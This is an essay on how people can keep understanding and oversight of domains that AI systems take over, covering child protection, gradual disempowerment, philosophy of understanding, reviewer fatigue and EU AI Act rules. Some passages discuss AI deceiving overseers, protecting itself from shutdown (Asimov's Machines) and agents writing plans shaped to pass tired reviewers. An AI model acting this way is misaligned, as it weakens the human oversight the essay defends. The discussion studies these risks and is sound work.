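People can notice errors in the model's predicted storm tracks without understanding the domain or why the model works. Forecasters publish a track, and after the storm has passed, anyone with a map can measure the error. If the model became less accurate, people would probably see it in the scores within a season. A model could still fail on a rare type of storm without much effect on its average score, and experts from the Hurricane Center did work with Google DeepMind on the research. Even so, a country would be in much less danger if it kept only a few meteorologists than if it stopped measuring forecast errors.

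Suppose an AI system advises child protection officials on which children to remove from their parents. If a child stays and comes to harm, officials may learn of it years later or never. If they remove the child, nobody can find out what would have happened at home. Suppose the system's criteria then drift, so that it recommends removing more children, including 20 a year who would have been safe at home. The number of children harmed at home would not rise. It might even fall, if some of the other extra removals protected a child, and officials who watched only that number would think the system was improving.

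People also disagree about how to weigh a child's safety against keeping a family together, and their views have changed. For much of the twentieth century, Australian authorities took Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children from their families, and many officials believed they were helping. The national government apologised in 2008. The families knew without any expertise that something terrible was happening, but they lacked the power to make officials listen. Better-trained reviewers would therefore not have been enough to protect them.

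In a domain like this, the results of decisions reveal so little that somebody has to judge the decisions themselves. But poor feedback also makes it hard for people to become good judges. A social worker who never learns what would have happened to a child can't easily correct a mistaken belief about which homes are dangerous. Assuming that reviewers recognise 80% of wrong decisions may be realistic for reading scans but far too optimistic for child protection. So the argument for keeping human understanding is strongest where people have the most trouble acquiring it. Their understanding would still be useful for questioning the system's reasons, finding facts that it lacked and hearing what the family has to say.

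### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a match may end because people have stopped doing the work. Governments and companies served people partly because they needed people's work. A state that ruined its farmers collected less tax, and a hospital that ignored its nurses might have none left to run the wards. As AI takes over such work, institutions have less reason to respond to people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues call the result "gradual disempowerment" and argue that it could become permanent even if AI never suddenly seizes power.

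If reliance on human experts helps keep a system's criteria matched to people's own, losing that expertise does two kinds of damage. People become worse at noticing when the criteria no longer match, and they lose one of the things that kept them matched. When only nurses can run a ward, they can refuse to carry out a bad policy. If a system can run the ward without them, their refusal puts much less pressure on the hospital.

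Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and it would be historically odd for a society to slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Institutions also serve people for reasons other than need. Wealthy countries spend a great deal on pensioners, whose work they no longer need, because pensioners vote, have legal rights and have children who care about them. These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. But opponents have to understand what they are opposing, and they have more influence if they can offer to do the work another way.

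*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to a system with better values could be a grave mistake. It also asks why people couldn't deal with problems as they emerge. The first point has force, but the second assumes that people would notice the problems in time, which is the point in dispute.

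People must also be able to act on what they notice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal authority to switch a system off, and physical access to the switch, while having no workable alternative to the system. In practice, people need to be able to reverse the decision to delegate. This weakens the case for relying on results alone, even in weather forecasting. People can see from a good record of results that a model has failed, but they still need a replacement or somebody who can repair it.

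### When the domain is building AI

AI systems could become the only ones that understand how to build AI. Several replies to the argument would then fail together, because they depend on engineers who understand AI. Such engineers might show that a system's match is robust, or choose checking systems whose errors are independent. Without them, people would have to trust an AI system on both points. If only AI systems understood home care or weather forecasting, people could still turn to human experts in AI for help.

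The domain also provides both fast and slow feedback. Developers can learn within hours whether a new model solves more mathematics problems than the last one. They may not learn for years whether the new model's criteria match human values in situations that haven't arisen, and people disagree about what would count as a match. Developers under pressure to make progress will pay more attention to the quick results, and so would an AI system that had learned the job from them.

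Mistakes in this domain can also spread to every other domain, because each generation of systems helps set the criteria for the next. Suppose each generation loses agreement with people on 1% of the decisions where the previous generation agreed with them. If nothing corrects these losses, agreement will be lost on about 10% of the original decisions after ten generations and about 40% after fifty, though no single step would look alarming. A system that designed the tests for its successor might also build its own errors into them.

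The assumption that nothing corrects the losses may be too pessimistic. A system whose criteria robustly matched human values would have good reason to preserve the match in its successor, and it might test for drift more thoroughly than people could. It could also teach people how the new system worked. A proof checker like Lean might help verify parts of the design, although someone would still have to define "matches human values" correctly.

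This hopeful account depends on the first system in the chain having a robust match. People therefore have most reason to be careful with the last generation of AI they understand well enough to examine themselves. Its successors may keep a robust match without human help, but they may also inherit a coincidental one, in which case the later systems people would ask for a second opinion would share the fault.

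## Whether anything is lost if the match is perfect and permanent

Suppose engineers build a system that never makes a mistake in its domain, and they know that its match with human values is robust. Nobody then needs to understand the domain to catch errors or repair faults. The last human experts could retire without endangering anyone, but people might still lose something else.

Plato's *Meno* contains a small version of this problem. A traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa, a Greek city, arrives just as surely as one who knows the way. Plato's answer was that knowledge is more firmly tied down than true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates this with a road that at first seems to lead in the wrong direction, which might make a traveller with only a true belief lose confidence. But a traveller following a guide they know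 to be perfect has no reason to lose confidence. If understanding the route is still better than following the guide, the reason must be something other than getting to Larissa.

### Machines that run the world economy

Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", in which four giant computers, the Machines, run the world economy in the mid-21st century. They obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a person or let a person come to harm. War and famine are over. Nobody can check the Machines' work, because mathematicians used each artificial brain to help design a more complicated one until the designs were ten steps beyond anything they could follow.

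Then small things go wrong. The steel industry produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and output drops at a Spanish mercury mine. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks a Machine about the steel and gets the reply "The matter admits of no explanation." He suspects that members of a society opposed to the Machines are disobeying them, and he wants to outlaw the society.

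Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells him that disobedience wouldn't work, because the Machines would learn how far each executive departs from their instructions and adjust the instructions to compensate. She thinks the Machines caused the trouble to ease their opponents out of important jobs while hurting them as little as possible. Humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed the Machines, so the First Law requires them to protect themselves. It also requires them to hide what they are doing, because the truth would make people unhappy.

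Byerley objects that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it "never had any, really", since people were always at the mercy of the climate, wars and economic forces they didn't understand. He finds this horrible, and she thinks it may be wonderful. LitCharts' *Human Superiority and Control*, a study guide, concludes that Asimov thought people were not wise enough to control their own destinies. But that is Calvin's opinion, and Asimov leaves her argument with Byerley unsettled. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* is fairer to both characters because it finds both anxiety about losing control and the claim that people never had it in the story.

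Byerley's horror is poor evidence that people need to understand the economy, because the Machines also deceive people and decide what is good for them. Calvin says the best future for humanity might be a farming society or a rigid caste system, and that the Machines would take people there, preferably without telling them. Criteria that matched human values would reflect how much most people dislike deception and would hate a caste system. In a fair test, the Machines would answer Byerley honestly, but in terms he couldn't follow.

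### An earring whose advice is always right

Scott Alexander's parable of the Whispering Earring, from his blog post *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), avoids part of this problem. The earring has no goals of its own and tells its wearers whatever will make them happiest. Its advice is not always the best possible, but it is always better than the wearer's own ideas. The first thing it tells every wearer is "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer keeps it on, it advises at first only on major decisions, then on breakfast, and eventually on how far to contract each muscle. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved. After their deaths, priests find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with deliberate thought, has wasted away.

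One of the parable's first commenters didn't see why it mattered who was living such a good life, as long as somebody was. Alexander replied by asking whether the commenter would swallow a parasitic worm that ate their brain, took over their goals and then lived a better version of their life. *The Whispering Earring (Scott Alexander)*, a forum thread, quotes his later explanation that he had meant to warn against becoming too powerful yourself, but most readers have taken the parable as a warning against handing over your decisions.

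*Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, a 2026 essay, defends the earring. It argues that if the wearer still has the same loves, tastes and memories after the neocortex has gone, the earring must now be storing them, so the wearer has moved to better hardware rather than died. The author, who takes stimulants for ADHD and fully identifies with the person they make possible, thinks the earring likewise removes obstacles between people and what they already want. On this reading, the earring's first piece of advice is a form of informed consent for people who would regard the change as death.

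A commenter objects that a copy of a person would make that person's decisions, whereas the earring makes better ones. Another points out that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied a computer's moves, he would win more games, "but he will play less chess". The author answers that people who enjoy playing should play, and people who only want to win should use the computer. This is sensible, but it implies that someone who wanted to play would lose something by copying the computer's moves to win.

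The parable also supports the earring less than its defender believes. The essay counts the wearers' records in the earring's favour because in them nobody regretted obeying it and everyone who disobeyed it came to regret doing so. But everyone who kept the earring on had disobeyed its first piece of advice, which was to take it off. If the earring is always right, they would have been better off without it, and if the records are complete, they all came to regret wearing it. Because Alexander built a loss into the story, we can't use it to judge whether a perfect and permanent match would involve one.

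The wearers also lose the ability to think about anything, whereas people who leave storm forecasting to a machine can still think about everything else. Another commenter on Alexander's post thought the wasted brains made the harm too obvious and proposed a harder case, in which glasses make good choices look attractive, so that salad tastes amazing and dishonest people look dishonest. A dial controls the strength, and the wearer still makes every decision. Someone could eat well for life with these glasses without understanding anything about nutrition, and it is much harder to say what that person has lost.

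### Understanding as an achievement

One answer is that the person misses out on an achievement. Jonathan Kvanvig argued in a 2003 book that understanding has special value because it involves grasping how pieces of information fit together, which someone can fail to do while knowing every piece. Duncan Pritchard tied this value to achievement, which he defined as success through one's own ability and considered valuable for its own sake. An archer's hit is an achievement if it comes from skill, but not if a gust of wind carries the arrow to the target. People can know something because someone told them, but understanding why it is so takes more of their own ability. Someone who follows a perfect system gets the right answer, but the system deserves most of the credit.

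Many successes, such as raising an arm, are too easy to have much value. Pritchard therefore relies on strong achievements, which take significant skill or overcome a significant obstacle. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, say a key step in his argument is the claim that understanding why something is so always involves a strong achievement. Whiting, in *Epistemic value and achievement*, denies that coming to understand something has to be an achievement at all. For example, a child on a seesaw with an adult may see at once why her end stays in the air. This is a problem for a general theory of understanding, but not for understanding a whole domain, which takes years to master.

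Difficulty alone doesn't make an achievement worthwhile. Memorising a telephone directory is difficult, but few people would regret that nobody does it. So the value of understanding a domain must depend partly on the domain. And if a domain is valuable because it is deep and difficult, people who lose it could turn to another deep and difficult one.

In *Understanding and veritism*, Pritchard also describes veritism, a view on which understanding matters less. It holds that truth is the fundamental good in inquiry, and that the value of knowledge and understanding in inquiry comes from their relation to truth. On this view, people with a perfect system would lose little, because they could have as many true beliefs as they had time to ask for. But they might not know what to ask, as Cohn argues of mathematics.

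Even if understanding has final value, other things can outweigh it. If a perfect system saved 50 more patients a year than a hospital's doctors, hardly anyone would sacrifice those patients so that the doctors could achieve the diagnoses themselves. But the doctors wouldn't have to give up that achievement entirely. They could work out a diagnosis before looking at the system's answer, just as people still climb mountains that have a cable car to the top. The achievement argument is therefore a good reason to keep learning possible, but a weaker reason to ensure that every domain always has experts.

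### Right action for reasons you grasp

Alison Hills, who describes understanding as a set of six abilities, thinks it has a special role in ethics. Someone who wonders whether to eat meat can reasonably take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but it seems odder to take the friend's word that eating meat is wrong and stop thinking about it. Hills explains the difference in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and restates her explanation in *Moral Testimony* (2013).

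Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone said it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well but isn't responding to the reasons that make the action right, so Hills thinks the action is right but lacks moral worth. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass". If everyone followed an adviser that was never wrong about ethics, nobody would do wrong, but on Hills's account few people's actions would have moral worth.

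Other philosophers dispute this. Markovits argues that people who act on moral advice can be doing the right thing for the right reason, just as a patient can when taking medicine on a doctor's advice. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that advice gives people knowledge at best, not understanding, but denies that they would do better to ignore reliable advice. Hills herself accepts that some people should defer, such as Peter, an example she takes from Karen Jones. Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, so he should believe the women who point it out. Everyone would likewise be less reliable than a system that never errs.

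Insisting on your own judgement can also be selfish. Suppose judges working alone pass two unjust sentences in every hundred, and a perfect system passes none. A judge who ignored the system for the sake of her own moral worth and development would be letting other people go to prison unjustly. She would do better to follow the system and then try to understand its sentence. Hills allows for something like this, because she thinks virtuous people take advice and talk moral problems through.

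Hills's argument also requires less understanding of a domain than it first seems to. A social worker who takes a child into care only because a system recommends removal is relying entirely on the system's moral judgement. But if the system predicts that the child will almost certainly suffer a serious injury at home within a month, and the social worker acts to prevent it, she is acting on the reason that makes removal right. She doesn't need to know how the system predicts injuries. People could leave the science of prediction to machines and still have the moral understanding that Hills cares about, as long as the machines can present the relevant facts simply enough.

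In bookkeeping, the moral question is usually easy, since everyone agrees that the figures should be honest. An accountant who relies on a perfect program to calculate a lorry's depreciation loses no moral worth. In planning home care, the moral question is harder to separate from the technical one. A decision may depend on hundreds of small effects on a patient and her family, and whoever chooses which of them to mention has already influenced the judgement.

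### Decisions that people cannot contest

Another objection to a perfect system is that it would make people unfree. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, bases this objection on Philip Pettit's political philosophy. Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain of the other's choices. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect people's interests as they see them. Citizens can prevent a government's power from being arbitrary by contesting its decisions and, ultimately, removing it. Sparrow argues that people could neither contest a superintelligent system's decisions nor remove it. However kind the system was, they would be like pets that run around the house only because a good owner lets them.

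Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that the same reasoning would give people a reason to want God not to exist, since they couldn't contest God's decisions either. Luck thinks people should want as much freedom as they can have while still allowing a good agent to step in when that is right. For example, a decadent future humanity might decide to destroy every alien civilisation that could threaten it. An AI that stopped this would dominate people, but Luck considers it better than an AI that could never act against their interests. The argument is persuasive for emergencies, but it does little to justify a system that routinely makes all the decisions in a domain.

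A permanent match may remove much of Sparrow's worry. He allows that freedom might survive if the system could never act against people's interests. But he doubts anyone could build it that way, and he fears that its fixed idea of those interests might come to differ from people's own. A robust match, however, would follow people's values as they changed. People would then control the system much as they control their heating with a thermostat, whether or not they know how the boiler works.

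Domination is therefore a different problem from lack of understanding. A prisoner who understands every rule of the prison is still dominated, and people in a warm house aren't dominated just because they don't understand the heating. On Pettit's view, people need understanding mainly so that they can contest decisions. They might also need it when there is no conflict, because they have to know what to ask for, as with a thermostat. That is easy for room temperature but much harder for medicine or flood control.

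In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) argues that government procedures are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both participation and understanding harder.

Danaher doesn't think it is enough to know what a system is for. If a tax agency uses a program to choose whom to audit, citizens must be able to examine the factors it uses, though not every detail. Otherwise the state would be coercing people without respecting them as moral equals. It wouldn't help much if a few programmers understood the system, because the public would then have to defer to them.

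Someone who judges governments purely by results will reject Danaher's first premise. Danaher answers that if only results mattered, cruelty to witnesses could be legitimate whenever it produced more accurate evidence. This is a good reason to care about procedures, but a procedure can be obscure without being cruel. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because of the rights violations that follow from it. A secretive minister, for example, may be hiding a bribe. The paper also argues that the usual obligations of human officials seem not to apply to algorithms in the same way. It concludes only that critics of rule by algorithm need a better argument, not that such rule is legitimate.

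If a court used a machine that convicted all of the guilty and none of the innocent, most people would probably still want the accused to hear the charge and the evidence. The hearing could no longer prevent mistakes, but giving people reasons for their punishment treats them as capable of responding to reasons, which seems worth keeping. The court could give those reasons by describing the crime, even if nobody understood how the machine had identified the culprit. Danaher's argument is therefore stronger as a demand that people receive reasons for the decisions that affect them than as a demand that they understand the whole system.

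### The case for letting the domain go

Someone could accept all of these arguments and still think the loss is small, because patients mostly want to get well. A parent whose child recovers from leukaemia would find it strange if the doctor complained that the treatment had left nothing for doctors to work out.

People have also lost many skills without regret. Before Britain decimalised its currency in 1971, clerks could add long columns of pounds, shillings and pence in their heads. Hardly anyone can do this now or minds the loss. People do mourn when the last speaker of a language dies, but unlike column addition, a language carries a community's songs and jokes. Storm forecasting probably falls between the two.

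People already don't understand most of what they rely on. With the telephone network, this was harmless because somebody could still find each fault. A perfect system has no faults to find, so nothing would change for a customer who never understood it when the last expert retired. Danaher considers people's dependence on experts a compromise that they should overcome if they can. But he offers no easy way to do so, and most people seem content to depend on experts.

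Sometimes the experts don't fully understand their own work either. In Asimov's story, buyers grade cotton by feeling a tuft, listening to it crackle and touching it with their tongues, and they can't explain how they decide. If a machine learned to do this, people would lose a skill but very little knowledge that anyone could have explained.

People could use the time they would have spent learning the domain to understand something else. If 1,000 people in each generation spend ten years mastering it, leaving it to a machine frees 10,000 years of study per generation. No one can understand more than a tiny part of the world, so perhaps people should concentrate on the parts where nobody has good answers yet.

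This is a convincing reason to let some domains go, but it doesn't show that understanding has only instrumental value, because anyone who offers other understanding as compensation already thinks understanding is worth having. The compensation also becomes less certain as people give up more domains. The number of advanced questions on Stack Overflow fell along with the number of basic ones, so people may not put the effort they save into harder problems. And if perfect systems took over every domain, people would have no practical reason to study anything and would learn only what interested them.

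### Whether the assumption defeats itself

If people value understanding, criteria that ignore it don't match their values, so a system that let all human understanding disappear would not be a perfect match. The 25 Fields Medallists who called solved problems only a proxy for understanding evidently value it, and so do many people who will never prove a theorem. An anonymous comment on Alexander's post makes the same point about a sudoku. People who want to solve the puzzle themselves don't get what they want if somebody reads them the answers, so an earring that served their goals would have to leave most of the thinking to them.

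The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a perfect match would preserve human expertise in every domain, because people value other things too. Suppose a town would like its doctors to understand medicine, but would rather have the 50 extra lives a year. A system that matched the town's values would save the lives, even if it couldn't also preserve the expertise. A perfect match guarantees that such a trade is worth making, but the town would still lose something it cared about.

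It also matters whether the system serves people one at a time or together. A town's 20,000 residents might each be willing to pay $5 a year for somebody to keep understanding its water supply, though none wants to spend years learning about it. Together they would pay $100,000, enough for an engineer. A system that only does what each resident asks will never give the town an engineer, because no resident asks to become one. To match what the residents want as a community, it would have to propose that they hire one.

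A robust match also follows people's values when they change. After two generations without human doctors, people may no longer care whether anyone understands medicine. The system would then match their values perfectly, though their grandparents would have been appalled. Asimov's official in charge of Europe is similarly content with her region's gentle decline, which she compares to Greece under Roman rule, "a sort of death, but it was restful". If losing understanding also makes people stop wanting it, a system could satisfy them without preserving it. To rule this out, the assumption would have to specify which ways of changing people's values are acceptable, and people don't agree about that.

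The self-defeat argument also concerns only what people value. If Pritchard is right that understanding is valuable as an achievement, it may be valuable even to people who have stopped caring about it. In that case, a system could match everyone's values perfectly while something valuable disappeared.

### If the system offers to teach

The system could also offer to teach anyone who wanted to learn. Because it never errs, its pupils would not have to worry that its explanations were wrong, but they would still have to practise. Hills compares moral understanding to know-how such as swimming, which people seldom acquire from an explanation, and says they have to develop it through practice. Cohn makes a similar claim about mathematics. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* criticises Hills's account for leaving out the importance of first-personal experience. If that is correct,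 someone who had never faced a hard moral choice would lack something that no teacher could supply.

When learners practise on real cases that a perfect system could have handled, other people suffer from their mistakes. In many domains, learners could practise on old or invented cases instead. Trainee forecasters can predict last year's storms without endangering anyone, and a good prediction is still an achievement. This works less well in ethics, because a person can judge an imaginary dilemma correctly and still lack the courage to act in a real one.

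A system that matched its pupils' values would sometimes have to withhold answers, as the guided tutor in the Turkish school experiment did. One reader of Alexander's parable proposed wearing the earring only a day or two a week, and taking it off for a month if it ever recommended something for no plausible reason. That would leave plenty of time to practise, but the wearer would go without perfect advice on most days. Another reader asked whether people learn faster with the earring or without it, and was willing to consider it as a learning aid.

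Some domains may be too complicated for anyone to learn. Danaher doubts that modest improvements from drugs or implants would let people keep up with algorithms, because the algorithms may work in ways far beyond even the cleverest people. He is also skeptical of giving everyone a personal AI to explain the others. He notes that in chess teams of people and computers, top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. If a subject is beyond human ability, a teacher can offer only a simplified version. Understanding that version would be an achievement, but people would still not understand the domain itself.

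### Whose understanding counts

Suppose 1,000 people understand how to manage a country's rivers, and over a few decades the number falls to one and then to none. If each person's understanding is valuable as a separate achievement, almost all of the loss has happened before the last expert retires. If it matters only that somebody understands rivers, the entire loss happens when the last expert retires. Danaher would not be satisfied even with the original 1,000, because millions of other people have to obey flood rules they don't understand. Hills would ask whether the person who decides which valley to flood grasps the reasons for choosing it.

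It isn't obvious why the last expert should matter more than the 999 before. One reason is that people take pride in what humanity has worked out. Many are proud that humans discovered why the stars shine, though few could explain it. They might feel the same about a discovery by a system humans built, as parents do about their children's discoveries. But a more personal reason is that as long as someone understands a subject, everyone else knows that a person like them can, and that they might too if they tried.

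A society could leave its bookkeeping to a perfect system and lose little except a skill that some people enjoyed, because the correct depreciation on a lorry follows from rules that someone has already written down, whether or not any accountant remembers them. It would lose more by leaving its ethics and politics to one. The right balance between an elderly person's safety and her freedom depends at least partly on what people value, and they often discover what they value by arguing about real cases and living with the results. If they left all such decisions to a system, they would lose their main way of finding out what they wanted it to do, and it would have to match values that nobody was working out any more. It might correctly predict what people would have concluded if they had thought about it, but they would then be like Hills's shopkeeper, doing the right thing only because someone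 said so.

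## How much human understanding is enough, and how to keep it

A community that wants to keep some human understanding of a domain has to decide what its human experts should do. They can have four jobs: noticing when the AI system goes wrong, running the domain at a reduced level without it, rebuilding the domain's methods if they are lost, and teaching newcomers. These jobs require different people and very different numbers of them.

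### Four jobs for a reserve

Suppose one person working full time can decide 800 of the 10,000 home care requests that the system decides each year. Reviewing a random 200 decisions would take that person about three months. Deciding all the requests without the system would take 13 people, or three if they handled only the most urgent fifth. These people would have to be available on the day the system failed, so they would normally need other work that they could drop.

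Rebuilding a domain requires people who understand the principles behind its methods, as the chemists who recovered Fogbank did. They can do this even if they rarely do the work themselves, and a few of them at a university could serve a whole country. Teachers, however, have to practise regularly, find cases for learners to work on and stay until the learners are ready. If training takes five years and each expert has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, a lone teacher has a 59% chance of staying long enough. With three teachers, the chance that at least one stays is 93%.

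A single remaining expert can't do any of these jobs securely. In the home care example, that person could handle 8% of the requests in an emergency. An expert who shares one of the system's blind spots will miss the same errors every time, and no colleague will point them out. The expert may know how to do the work but not why it succeeds, like the people who made Fogbank in the 1980s. The expert may also resign, as AccComp's key user did.

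### Regular work without the system

The simplest way to keep a skill is to use it, so employers can schedule some work without the system. Aviation regulators have encouraged this for years. ICAO's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory from the UN's aviation agency, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes of an average flight.

In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, issued *SAFO 17007*, a safety alert about manual flying. Flight data had shown "an increase in manual handling errors", according to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*. The FAA wants airlines to encourage manual flying on ordinary flights as well as in training. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) explains that crews should weigh the risks before switching off the automation and choose times when they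 have little else to do.

This is advice, as is the FAA's longer *Flightpath Management* (2022), which offers "guidance and recommended practices". US rules do require airline pilots to practise some manual flying in simulators. But five years after the FAA issued the alert, its *Survey of Industry’s Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2022) describes a plan to ask airlines how they had used it. The FAA expected pilots to have even fewer chances to practise in future.

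Hand-flying may also be the wrong thing to practise, since the Boeing 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested were better at it than at navigating or diagnosing faults. A few extra minutes of hand-flying on a clear day would do little for those weaker skills. Pilots could practise them in a simulator, where mistakes endanger nobody, but simulator time is expensive. An airline also can't learn from the study how much practice would be enough.

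Practice on real flights also carries a safety risk. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, recommended that airlines formally assess the risks of practising manual flying with passengers on board.

### Holding AI back during training

Newcomers have no existing skill to maintain, so they need a period when AI doesn't do their work for them. Rousse and Scapini want employers to create protected roles for novices, with small assignments that have real consequences, regular review by a person and a shared library of cases where AI failed. They don't think novices must do everything by hand. A trainee accountant could skip many routine reconciliations, as long as they do enough to recognise when the AI's version looks wrong.

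Nobody has tested this programme. The closest evidence comes from the guided tutor in the Turkish school and from Shen and Tamkin's programmers, but both experiments were far too short to show how long a surgeon or an accountant should work unaided. A sensible rule would give trainees the AI once they can find errors that an instructor has hidden in its work, rather than after a fixed period.

The main drawback of having trainees work unaided is that they work more slowly. If a trainee works at half speed for two years, the employer loses a year's output. A rival that trains nobody can use the money it saves to offer that trainee higher pay afterwards. Individual employers will therefore tend to train too few people. A profession can reduce this problem by requiring a period of unaided work for a licence, because then every licensed person an employer could hire will have done it.

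### Keeping reviewers alert

Many organisations plan to rely on people to supervise AI agents and approve their actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this work weakens the attention and skill it requires. People who face a long series of approval requests stop reading them closely. If developers then train the next agent on those approvals, it may learn to write plans that are easy to skim rather than correct.

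Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies but report no experiment of their own. They take most of the remedies from earlier research, much of it on other kinds of automation. Their two new proposals are to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise and whether an agent's writing style changes as its reviewers tire. They recommend combining several remedies and call for research on how well these work with AI agents.

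One of the older remedies is rotation, moving people between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which people who took back an automated task for ten minutes noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards. So a short spell of manual work can restore attention, but the experiment doesn't show that rotation preserves expertise for years. People who move between too many tasks may also not become expert in any of them.

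Managers of the home care system could also plant known errors in the AI's output to check whether their reviewers can still catch them. If managers planted 20 wrong decisions a year, reviewers who recognise 80% of errors would catch about 16, and reviewers who recognise 2% would probably catch none. However, somebody has to know home care well enough to invent convincing errors. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge their staff.

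### Judging before the AI answers

Reviewers can't copy the AI's answer if they have to record their own first. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and point out that it also leaves a record for later checks. But people who have already given an answer may be reluctant to change it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that when the AI correctly contradicted people's initial judgement, they accepted its answer only 34% of the time.

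Berger and colleagues studied a method in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer, so nobody has to weigh the AI's advice.

They compared this independent method with ordinary AI advice in ten datasets containing 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding growths during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The independent method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. Experience with the task didn't change the result much, since the people who did best unaided were also more accurate with this method than with advice.

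The researchers calculated the method's accuracy by pairing judgements that people had already made, and did not try it in a working clinic or court. The method would need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A hospital could save money by letting junior doctors judge first and asking senior doctors only to settle disagreements.

The method did well because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice. People tended to struggle with the same cases as the AI, so the second person rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received them as advice. This is a serious weakness in a human reserve meant to catch the system's mistakes. The record of disagreements could still help, because a sudden increase would suggest that the system or the cases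 had changed.

The method also depends on human skill. If a person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a and all errors are independent, the method is right with probability

ah + h²(1 − a) + ah(1 − h)

If the AI is right 90% of the time, this method beats the AI alone only if people are right more than 75% of the time. If the AI is right 99% of the time, people need to be right about 91% of the time. So as AI improves, people must become more skilled for their judgements to add any accuracy, but deskilling would make them less accurate. Berger and colleagues suggest that independent judgement may protect people's skills, because someone decides every case without the AI's help, but they did not measure this.

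### Explanations that people can use

Regulators or employers could also require AI systems to explain their results. In principle, a reviewer could then check the reasons as well as the answer, and a later team could use the explanations to rebuild the method.

Explanations have a mixed record of improving decisions. Four of Berger and colleagues' datasets included advice with explanations, in 16 versions. The independent method was still more accurate in 11 of them, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. Those last three all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, at which people on their own were barely better than chance. Expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice. Mitchell and colleagues add that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust and require the critical skills that reliance on AI may weaken.

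A better requirement would be that somebody has used the explanation to answer a what-if question, as Bloom and van Doorn did with the AI's proof about unit fractions. That took two specialists weeks of work, so nobody could do it for each of 10,000 home care decisions. It would be more realistic to do it once for each method a system uses repeatedly, and again when the method changes.

### What European law requires of overseers

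*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let overseers understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

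The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

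*Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Neither article ensures that such people exist. The Act also requires organisations to support their staff's "AI literacy", but this means knowledge about AI, not about medicine or lending. Since the 2026 changes, the Act has stated that organisations don't have to guarantee any individual's level of AI literacy, according to *AI literacy* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Companies often assume that pointing to an organisational chart proves competent oversight, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

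A hospital that can't find a competent overseer would break the law by using the system, which gives it some reason to train one. But hiring a radiologist from another hospital is cheaper. If every hospital does this, they can all comply for decades while the number of radiologists falls, and the shortage becomes obvious only when the last generation retires. Governments could prevent this by charging every user of such a system a fee that pays for training places.

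### What practice costs patients

Keeping people in practice can mean giving somebody a worse result today. Suppose 1,000 patients a year have a serious disease that shows on a scan. A hospital's AI system misses 20 of them, and radiologists working alone would miss 60. To keep their skills, the radiologists read a tenth of the scans without the system. Of the 100 patients with the disease in that group, they miss six instead of two, so four more patients a year go undiagnosed.

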